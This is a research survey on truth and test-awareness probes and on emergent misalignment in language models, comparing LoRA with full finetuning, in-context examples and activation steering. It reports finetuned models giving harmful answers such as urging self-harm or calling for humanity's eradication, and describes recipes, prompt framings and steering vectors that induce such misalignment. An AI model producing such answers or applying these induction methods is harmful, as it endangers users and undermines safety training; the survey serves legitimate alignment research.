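High selectivity suggests that the probe's accuracy comes from the model's representations, but this check can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control task. Its selectivity of 20 points made it look the worst of the methods compared, though another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Contrary to the check's assumption, activations can contain the answers to this random task, because they carry information about which word the model is reading, and that word determines the tag.

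A good control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let the model answer directly when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. The control shuffled labels among activations from the same position, which kept this shortcut and removed any other signal. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

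Testing probes on new kinds of data also partly answers the objection. A linear probe trained on sums of small numbers can't do harder addition by itself, so Mallen's results on hard questions suggest that the models had already computed something useful. But the team also found that random directions, with only their sign fitted to labelled data, fairly often separated true from false reasonably well. A modest score on new data is therefore weak evidence that training found a special direction for truth.

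### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even a selective probe can read information that has no effect on the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this as a separate problem from probes that exploit noise or rely on a correlated feature. Control tasks don't address it, so the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

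Mallen and colleagues did this by reflecting each activation vector h along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − 2[(h − μ)·w]w

Here μ is the average activation and w has length 1. If h lies 3 units from the average along w on the "true" side, h′ lies 3 units from it on the "false" side, and the components perpendicular to w stay the same. Directions from the difference of averages changed the models' answers far more than those from logistic regression. So the most accurate probe doesn't necessarily find the direction that most affects the model's answers. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the difference of averages generalized best.

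*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a more detailed test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The study ranked these features by how closely they matched a true/false probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe therefore picked up some features that the model uses and many that it hardly uses.

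A smaller experiment was less favourable to probes. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a linear probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with up to 77% accuracy on unfamiliar facts. But changing the activations along the probe's direction did not affect the process that produced the false answers.

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. The model may store it in several places, or the intervention may produce activations unlike the model's normal ones, as Mallen and colleagues suspect happened in the early layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* guards against the second problem by counting only interventions that leave the output coherent. How much causal evidence a probe needs depends on its purpose. A probe that reliably flags false answers is useful even if the model never uses the direction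 the probe reads. To claim that the model itself knows the answer, researchers need evidence that the information affects what the model does, or that another method, such as a better prompt or further training, can elicit it.

### How the prompt changes the probe

A probe is applied to the activations a model produces while processing some text, and changing that text can change the result as much as changing the model does. Even so, comparisons between probes and prompts often treat the probe as a measure of the model alone.

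*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. The usual method subtracts average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use from those on prompts that announce a test, then checks how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, which gave 36 combinations, and put the same tasks inside them. Two directions from the same combination but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

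The wording also determined whether larger models seemed to make the distinction better or worse. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another, although the test was announced in the same words in both. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range. Four models are few for a correlation, but each combination gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test examples, and the sign also varied with wording in two other model families.

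Noël then applied the logic of control tasks to these directions, which involve no training on labelled examples. The tests in the scoring data were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the examples of ordinary use were real requests from users. The two groups look so different on the surface that even a direction built to contain no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

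Truth probes also change with the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probe directions were almost perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But differently worded instructions to judge a statement gave similar directions, so the main difference seems to be between just reading a statement and preparing to judge it.

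The instruction also affected how well probes transferred between topics. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the prompt contained only the statement. When the prompt also told the model to judge the statement, the probe's average AUROC on the same facts was 0.96. Whether researchers included the instruction would therefore determine whether they found that the model represents truth differently in arithmetic and geography or in a largely shared way. Even with the instruction, probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements that required counting several cities.

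Mallen's team found a similar problem when they varied the format of their questions. Contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap on Mistral 7B with one format, but about −1% with a random mixture of formats. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Contrast-consistent search may have fallen further because it is unsupervised and has no labels to help it ignore the format.

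A prompt can change how well a probe works without making the model's answers less accurate. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and compared prompts that asked for an immediate answer, a brief explanation or longer reasoning. On two multiple-choice datasets, asking for reasoning didn't lower answer accuracy, but the probes generally did worst after a brief explanation. By contrast, in *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found that adding an instruction to classify the input improved the transfer of safety probes to unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 AUC points, even when the classes were just "A" and "B".

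When a probe and a prompted answer disagree, researchers should check that the model was processing the same text for both. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) takes both readings from a single run. The prompt asks whether one thing causes another, a linear probe reads the activations, and the model's output layer produces a yes or no. The activations encoded the direction of causation even though the answers didn't express it. A difference in prompts can't explain this gap.

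Using the same prompt for both readings makes that comparison fair, but the result may still apply only to that wording. Adding test questions does little to help. Noël estimated that with one combination of prompts and unlimited test questions, about 2% of the variation in scores would reflect consistent differences between models. With unlimited prompt combinations and no extra questions, about 54% would.

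## Emergent misalignment under low-rank and full finetuning

Finetuning a language model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers have compared LoRA and full finetuning on this data in only one model family, where LoRA produced the effect and full finetuning produced little or none. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, both methods produced the effect at similar rates. Whether the finetuning method matters can therefore depend on the training data.

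### The discovery

Betley and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), finetuned GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The answers didn't mention the flaws, and nothing in the data stated a harmful intent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, recounts that on other subjects the finetuned model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for humanity to be eradicated. Models that Betley's team finetuned on secure answers to such requests didn't do this. The team called the effect emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues add to the definition that both the question and the harmful content must lie outside the subject of the training data, and that the model must not simply have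 become less capable.

The usual test has eight open-ended questions, none about code. The finetuned model answers each one many times, and a second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned by this measure. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley's team picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. This makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

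### Insecure code with LoRA and with full finetuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared LoRA with full finetuning on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same questions and the same judge. They tested both the base model, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct model, which has also been trained to follow instructions. They finetuned each on Betley's 6,000 insecure completions and, as a control, on 6,000 secure ones. LoRA had rank 32 and covered all the linear layers. Both methods used the same starting weights, prompt template, batch size and number of steps. Each finetuned model answered each of the eight questions 100 times. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of answers that were both coherent and misaligned, out of 3,200 across four random seeds.

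| Method and starting model | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, instruct | 3.41 | 0.09 |
| LoRA, base | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| Full finetuning, instruct | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Full finetuning, base | 0.06 | 0.09 |

With LoRA, insecure code raised the rate by 3.31 points in the instruct model (95% interval 0.84 to 6.28) and by 1.41 points in the base model (0.47 to 2.78). With full finetuning, both intervals included zero. The base model also shows this difference between LoRA and full finetuning, so instruction training can't be the cause. This is a borderline case of method dependence because the effect nearly disappears under full finetuning but doesn't reverse.

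The rates are low and vary widely between runs. The five LoRA runs on the instruct model, including one seed that isn't in the table, scored 4.75%, 5.12%, 5.50%, 2.88% and 0.12%. No fully finetuned model scored above 0.75%. Anyone who ran only the last LoRA seed would have found no difference between the methods. Five runs are also too few to estimate how often LoRA fails to produce the effect.

The judge also makes mistakes. One author, who couldn't see its labels, agreed with it on 60 of 80 answers that it had labeled misaligned. These errors affect both methods, so they probably don't explain a gap of 109 misaligned answers to 11. They matter more when the difference is only a few answers.

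### Learning rates and answers written in code

The main comparison used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full finetuning. These rates look the wrong way round, because *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full finetuning. However, LoRA's rate was less low than it looks, because Drake and Eberstadt divided α by the square root of the rank, which multiplied the correction by 64/√32 ≈ 11.3. The standard formula would have given a multiplier of 2 and made the first updates nearly six times smaller.

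The two methods had also run on different hardware with different training code. As a control, the team trained LoRA with the same script, optimizer and learning rate as full finetuning. LoRA still gave 3.50% misaligned answers on the instruct model and 2.75% on the base model, compared with 0.12% and 0.00% for full finetuning. The control has only one seed, but it makes the software and the learning rate unlikely causes of the difference.

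Another possibility is that full finetuning was poorly tuned, so the team tried five recipes on the instruct model, again with one seed. The last column below is the number of misaligned answers divided by the number of coherent prose answers. This ratio matters because models finetuned on code often answer questions of any kind with code, which this study doesn't count as misaligned.

| Full finetuning recipe | Misaligned answers out of 800 | Same, after secure code | Coherent prose answers | Misaligned share of those |
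|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 2 | 196 | 3.1% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7 | 1 | 429 | 1.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ (main recipe) | 1 | 2 | 87 | 1.1% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵, three passes | 0 | 2 | 81 | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0% |

With the same seed, 6.1% of LoRA's coherent prose answers were misaligned. At that rate, about five of the main full-finetuning recipe's 87 prose answers would be misaligned, and one was, which is only modest evidence of a difference. The evidence is much stronger for the recipe with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which had 7 misaligned answers when LoRA's rate would give 26. The recipe with the lowest learning rate had 6 when LoRA's rate would give 12, a gap that could be due to chance. The data therefore give stronger support to the claim that LoRA produces several times as much misalignment than to the claim that full finetuning produces none.

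Two further checks make it unlikely that the code answers are masking a large effect. After 11 of 750 steps of full finetuning, four-fifths of the answers weren't yet code, and only 6 of 800 were misaligned. The rate was no higher at any later checkpoint. The second check used the coding version of the model, fully finetuned and prompted to reason step by step before answering. This raised the share of prose answers from 26% to around 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

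### LoRA rank and the amount of training

If a low-rank update causes the broad effect, a higher rank should weaken it. Higher ranks did weaken the effect at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with one seed per rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, % of all answers | Misaligned, % of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

(The rank-32 figure comes from judging the first seed's answers a second time. The first judging gave 4.75%, which gives an idea of the noise.)

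But a higher rank also lets the model fit the training data more closely in the same number of steps. Drake and Eberstadt therefore repeated the runs at the lowest and highest ranks with two other learning rates.

| Learning rate | Rank 1: misaligned | Rank 1: final training loss | Rank 64: misaligned | Rank 64: final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0% | 0.254 | 5.1% | 0.155 |
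| 10⁻⁵ | 10.4% | 0.198 | 1.3% | 0.145 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8% | 0.179 | 0.6% | 0.142 |

Before the runs, the team predicted that rank 1 would give more misalignment at every learning rate. The prediction failed at the lowest rate, where the rank-1 model had learned nothing and wrote no code. Rank 64 at the lowest rate also gave more misalignment than rank 1 at the highest. In these six runs, misalignment rose when the model began to learn the task and mostly fell as it fit the data more closely. The team therefore treats the trend as a joint effect of rank and learning rate.

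But the amount of training doesn't explain the result for full finetuning. With the main recipe, full finetuning reached a loss of 0.20 to 0.22 and produced almost no misalignment, while the rank-1 model reached a similar loss and had a misalignment rate of 10.4%. At its lowest learning rate, full finetuning reached a loss of 0.159, about the same as LoRA in the control experiment, but its misalignment rate was 0.75%, compared with 3.5% for LoRA. So how closely a model fits the insecure code doesn't determine how broadly it becomes misaligned.

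Finetuning the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 at the same four ranks gave rates of about 2% or less, with no peak at low rank. Both tests used one seed and one learning rate. Since the learning rate changed the result so much at 32 billion parameters, the smaller models might still show a peak at a different learning rate.

Other studies find that misalignment increases with more training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on insecure code and saved the weights every five steps. In the seven runs that ended up misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early could often avoid it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used LoRA and found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. Zhang and Weckauff's clearest example used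 risky financial advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein used other models and much larger batches, so neither result directly contradicts Drake and Eberstadt's. But a researcher who tests only one checkpoint at one learning rate could measure the effect at its peak or miss it.

### Openly harmful advice

The contrast between the methods largely disappears when the training data are openly harmful. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) released datasets of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and showed that full finetuning on them also causes emergent misalignment, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found the same with full finetuning of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B. Read alone, these studies suggest that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on the finetuning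 method.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the medical advice on their own model, with one seed. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | LoRA, base | LoRA, instruct | Full finetuning, base | Full finetuning, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 22.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

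Full finetuning on bad medical advice also produced a misalignment rate of about 24% in the 7-billion-parameter model, so avoiding LoRA does not always prevent emergent misalignment. The results are also consistent with the earlier studies, which used openly harmful text rather than insecure code for full finetuning.

How explicit the harm in the training data is may help to separate code from advice, but it doesn't predict which kind of advice leads to the most misalignment. The explicitness of each dataset was rated separately. After full finetuning, models trained on insecure code (rated 38) gave 0.1% misaligned answers, compared with 21.7% for medical advice (rated 48), 13.9% for financial advice (rated 53), and 6.4% for advice on extreme sports (rated 66).

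Similar rates also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. LoRA and full finetuning on medical advice may therefore have produced models that are misaligned in different ways, which can't be determined from a single rate.

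### The persona explanation

Drake and Eberstadt explain why a smaller update would have a broader effect by building on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that corresponds to a misaligned persona. The feature exists before finetuning, and finetuning on harmful data activates it. On Drake and Eberstadt's account, a low-rank update can't easily build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so training instead strengthens the persona, which makes both insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects more likely. Full finetuning can build a narrow mechanism without relying on the persona. Both methods strengthen the persona when the training data is bad medical advice, because such advice is already close to what the persona would say.

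To test this, they estimated the persona direction P by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. They then measured Δ, the change that finetuning makes to the average activations on a fixed set of texts, and computed

cos(Δ, P) = Δ·P / (‖Δ‖ ‖P‖)

A positive value means finetuning moved the model toward the persona, and a random direction would give about zero. On the instruct model, the values were +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full finetuning.

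The fixed texts were the same answers that had defined P. When the team used 200 unrelated answers from the original instruct model instead, the values became −0.03, −0.04, −0.08 and −0.21. Full finetuning still has the lowest value, but LoRA no longer moves the instruct model toward the persona. In the base model, LoRA's value stays positive and full finetuning's stays negative. On the original texts, full finetuning on secure code moved the instruct model away from the persona almost as far as insecure code did (−0.065 against −0.073, averaged over four seeds), so the movement isn't specific to insecure code.

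P may also favour LoRA, because it was derived from the answers of LoRA-trained models. LoRA's weight changes for insecure code were 3.7 times as concentrated on P as expected by chance, compared with about 1.4 times for full finetuning. The team then built another persona direction without using any finetuned model. Contrary to their prediction, the weight changes were between 1.0 and 1.5 times as concentrated on that direction as expected by chance for every combination of method and data. The geometric evidence for the account is therefore weaker than the behavioural evidence that the two methods differ.

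Interventions during training provide better evidence. Removing P from the activations throughout LoRA training reduced misaligned answers to the eight test questions for insecure code from 4.75% to 1.62%, even though the team stopped removing it before the test. Removing a random direction left the rate at 4.38%, and two more seeds gave similar results. LoRA therefore seems to rely on this direction for much of the effect. Presenting the insecure code during training as a legitimate security exercise reduced the rate to zero in all three seeds. The persona account predicts this, since the exercise explains the code without a malicious persona. However, simpler accounts in which the model learns to misbehave only when given that description also predict it.

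The team tried to suppress the persona during full finetuning on bad medical advice by subtracting a persona direction from the activations, again stopping before the test. Misalignment instead rose from 19% to 28% at 32 billion parameters and from 24% to 50% at 7 billion, averaged over three seeds, while subtracting a random direction didn't raise it. They suggest that training compensates by moving further toward the persona, and they conclude that suppressing the direction works for covertly harmful data but not for openly harmful data. The experiments don't establish this, because the interventions also differed in other ways that could have changed the outcome. The successful one used LoRA and removed the whole component along P, however large it was, while the one that backfired used full finetuning and subtracted a set amount, which the weights could learn to add back.

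Under this account, the persona is also a shortcut to a lower training loss. At the start of training, pushing the activations toward the persona lowered the loss on insecure code (slope −0.52), while pushing them in a random direction had no effect. But the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit is unrelated to security flaws. After full finetuning, the slope on insecure code was close to zero, as expected if the model had found another solution.

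In a related explanation of emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues argue that being harmful in general is a more efficient and stable solution than being harmful on one subject, so training tends to find it first. Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by training LoRA on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No run fit the data as well as another while staying much better aligned. They didn't try full finetuning, which seems to find a narrow solution for insecure code.

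### How the two methods change the weights

The persona account depends on LoRA being limited in some way that full finetuning isn't. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of such a limit in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the fully finetuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems, and the model trained with rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4%. After training on a much smaller set of programming questions and answers, the LoRA models solved 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, while the rank-256 model matched full finetuning at just under 50%.

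During the long training on Python, full finetuning spread its changes to each weight matrix over many directions. Capturing 90% of the variance in these changes took a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people typically use for LoRA. This doesn't show that the task requires so many directions.

LoRA does less damage to other abilities than full finetuning. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully finetuned programming model averaged 41.4% and the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9%. In mathematics, the gap almost disappeared at rank 256. However, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still loses a substantial amount of the original model's performance.

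Forgetting earlier safety training doesn't explain emergent misalignment on insecure code. If it did, the method that usually forgets more would be expected to produce more misalignment, but it produced less. Drake and Eberstadt also measured how far each finetuned instruct model had moved back toward the base model. All four combinations of method and data moved back to about the same degree, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, but only one became broadly misaligned.

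Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a difference in the structure of the changed weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u vectors are perpendicular to each other, as are the v vectors, and the numbers σ run from largest to smallest. After full finetuning, the largest parts closely resembled those of the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the largest parts had vectors unlike any in the original. Shuttleworth's team call these intruder dimensions, and found them in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

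The intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting. In one mathematics model, shrinking the largest one in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. LoRA usually forgot less than full finetuning, even when both learned the task equally well, but it forgot more at high learning rates. It also degraded faster when one model was trained on six tasks in a row.

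Intruder dimensions don't fit the persona account neatly, because they are new, and in that account LoRA reuses something the model already had. Both could be true, since a new direction in one weight matrix can still contribute to an existing direction in the activations. Nobody in these studies has checked whether the intruder dimensions in a misaligned model do this.

### Equal learning without equal generalization

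Thinking Machines found that LoRA can learn as well as full finetuning. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate learning-rate search for each condition. On small and medium datasets, LoRA reached the same loss in about the same number of steps when it had enough rank and was applied to all layers. It fell behind when the dataset was too large for the number of trained weights, and sometimes when the batches were large. The dataset-size limit fits Biderman's result with 20 billion tokens. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full finetuning. *LoFT* (Tastan et al.) substantially narrowed the remaining gap by making the optimizer's internal averages behave as they would in full finetuning, so some of LoRA's shortfall comes from how it trains rather than from its rank.

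These results suggest that LoRA had enough capacity to learn insecure code narrowly. Thinking Machines estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per trained weight and that memorizing a dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. The 6,000 code examples had at most 1,024 tokens each, so memorizing them would take at most about 6 million bits. A rank-32 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model trains about 96 million weights, which could store about 190 million bits, and on a 32-billion-parameter model it trains more. Even a rank-1 LoRA could store roughly enough. LoRA also reached a lower final training loss than full finetuning when both used the same script and learning rate.

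So LoRA could fit the insecure code, but it found a different solution from full finetuning. Drake and Eberstadt tested whether the size of the weight change explained the difference. They repeated full finetuning with increasingly strong penalties for moving away from the original weights, and misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. They take this as evidence that the structure of the update matters and its size doesn't. But even the weakest penalty reduced the share of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, and the stronger ones reduced it to zero. A model that has hardly learned to write insecure code has little to generalize from, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of size.

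Thinking Machines compared low-rank and full finetuning by training loss and by scores on mathematics problems. These measures wouldn't have shown whether the two methods find different solutions, because neither would detect a model that writes the same code but gives harmful answers about something else.

### Evidence from other models

Outside Qwen2.5-32B, there is little direct evidence that LoRA and full finetuning differ. Drake and Eberstadt ran one seed on the coding version of the same model, where 16 of 400 answers were misaligned with LoRA and 1 of 160 with full finetuning. On Gemma-2-27B, insecure code barely produced the effect (1.7% of answers, against 0.5% in the control), so a second method could have reduced it only slightly.

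In many open models, LoRA does not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein used rank-32 LoRA to train 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned with one. Comparing LoRA with full finetuning is informative only in models where LoRA reliably produces the effect, and on this evidence, those are mostly too large for most researchers to finetune in full.

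Finetuning on insecure code has a strong effect on GPT-4o, but this doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI's study of the model's personas doesn't report whether the finetuning changed all of its weights. If it did, full finetuning can produce emergent misalignment from insecure code, and the result on Qwen2.5-32B is specific to that model or family. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to the misaligned persona in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure that distance in a closed model.

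## Emergent misalignment from prompts and steering

Emergent misalignment doesn't require any change to a model's weights. Some models give harmful answers to unrelated questions after reading a few narrow examples of harmful advice in their prompt, and experimenters can produce similar answers by adding a vector to the model's activations. But a model that becomes misaligned through finetuning may be unaffected by examples in its prompt. Changing the wording around the examples can also lower the rate of these harmful answers from over 30% to almost zero.

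### Harmful examples in the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that prompts can cause emergent misalignment. They attribute the effect to a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context strengthened the effect. Prompts in this line of work present harmful answers as a series of exchanges and leave the last answer for the model to write. These prompts both expose the model to harmful text and invite it to continue the pattern, so a high rate of misaligned answers can't show which of the two causes the misalignment.

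*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of putting the same eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports into a prompt. In one, the answers were examples of the assistant's behaviour, each following the question it answered. In the other, they appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, and a second model scored its answers with the usual thresholds for alignment and coherence. The team repeated this with ten separate draws of eight answers for each subject. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

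| Harmful advice | As examples | As documents | Gap, in points | Smallest and largest gap in ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6 | 0.6 | 30.0 | 11 and 41 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3 | 0.8 | 31.6 | 20 and 44 |

Overlap in subject between the prompts and the questions doesn't explain the result, though some of the 64 questions concern money or physical danger. On the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, 28.6% of answers were still misaligned with the finance examples in the prompt, compared with 1.1% with the finance documents. People who rated a sample of 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced them found a similar gap.

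The effect is far from universal. Grok 4.1 gave 10.9% misaligned answers with finance examples and none with documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none with either, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers from each of these models for each kind of prompt. If the answers were independent, a model with a true rate of 5% would give no misaligned answers in 32 about one time in five. These models could still show a small effect, but not one as large as Gemini's. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

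In Gemini, the misalignment rate fell from about 40% with two to eight finance examples to 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The test used only one set of examples, so the drop could also be due to the particular examples added.

### Different prompts with the same text

"Prompting" covers several methods, and their results can differ from each other as much as prompting results differ from finetuning results. Liu and colleagues presented the same eight finance answers to Gemini in eight ways, seven of which appear below. Each row is based on 128 answers.

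| How the prompt presented the harmful answers | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|
| Examples of the assistant's behaviour | 37.5 |
| Documents to consult | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, described as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, described as case reports | 0.8 |
| A log of the assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in that manner | 68.0 |

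Misalignment depends on whether the prompt presents the text as behaviour to continue and whether that text is harmful. The question-and-answer layout has almost no effect by itself, and the same request attached to harmless documents of matching length produced no misaligned answers. In a related test, a description of a harmful persona, without any examples, produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time.

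The apparent source of the text matters in some models. When asked to continue, Gemini gave 52.4% misaligned answers if the finance advice appeared as its own earlier replies and 44.8% if it appeared as the output of a software tool. For Grok, the figures were 35.2% and 1.0%. A researcher who tested only tool outputs would conclude that Grok isn't susceptible.

A system message, which carries the developer's instructions, can also cancel the effect. Four attacks had produced misaligned answers from Gemini 40% to 56% of the time. When the system message included an instruction to treat the inserted text as untrusted evidence, each attack produced no misaligned answers in 105 attempts.

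### Steering with the changes that finetuning made

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, took their steering vectors from finetuned models. They first trained a model on insecure code with LoRA. Then they ran the same 6,000 coding requests, without answers, through the original and finetuned models, and computed for each layer

v = average of (finetuned activation − original activation)

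They added 3v to the original model's activations at two to four middle layers while the model read the question and wrote its next three tokens. The table gives the percentage of coherent harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI.

| Model | StrongREJECT, LoRA | StrongREJECT, steering | HEx-PHI, LoRA | HEx-PHI, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
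| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The unmodified models scored between 0% and 4.3%. Steering gave a higher rate than LoRA in every row, and Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally the more severe risk. But the comparison depends on the steering strength. Adding v once at a layer would reproduce the average change that finetuning made there, and they added 3v at several consecutive layers. In a separate test on the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, adding 1v gave a rate of 0.3% and adding 2.5v gave 37.4%. At 5v, the model wrote almost nothing coherent and the rate was zero.

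Small differences in the table also mean little. Steering Qwen3.5-27B gives 23.3% on StrongREJECT in the main comparison but 33.6% in a comparison of layers, with what appear to be the same settings.

Finetuned models often put unnecessary code into their harmful answers, while steered models mostly answered in prose. On a scale from 0 to 100 for unwanted programming content, the harmful StrongREJECT answers from Qwen3.5-27B averaged 40 after LoRA finetuning and 11 under steering. Steering also produced harmful answers more often on requests about disinformation, illegal goods and non-violent crime, but less often in two of the other three StrongREJECT categories. The steered model sometimes complied with a request that the finetuned one refused.

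As a control, the team built a vector from a model finetuned on secure code. Steering with it produced no harmful answers, although the secure-code model itself gave harmful answers 9.9% and 15.0% of the time on the two tests. So the average change in activations doesn't reproduce every effect of finetuning. However, the team didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, and a shorter vector would have a weaker effect. This matters because they also cite earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals.

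A more basic problem with calling this emergent misalignment is that both tests consist of harmful requests, so they measure whether a model complies when it should refuse. Emergent misalignment mainly concerns harmful answers to harmless questions, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it had little effect on responses to harmful questions. The results in the table could therefore come mostly from weaker refusals.

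### Steering on harmless questions

Two other studies steered models as they answered the usual open-ended questions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered with features from sparse autoencoders. They used LoRA to finetune four models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and on good answers for comparison. They then looked for features that were more active in the models trained on harmful answers. From these features, they chose about 30 candidates per model based on their meaning, including ones related to manipulation, sarcasm or requests for an "uncensored" assistant.

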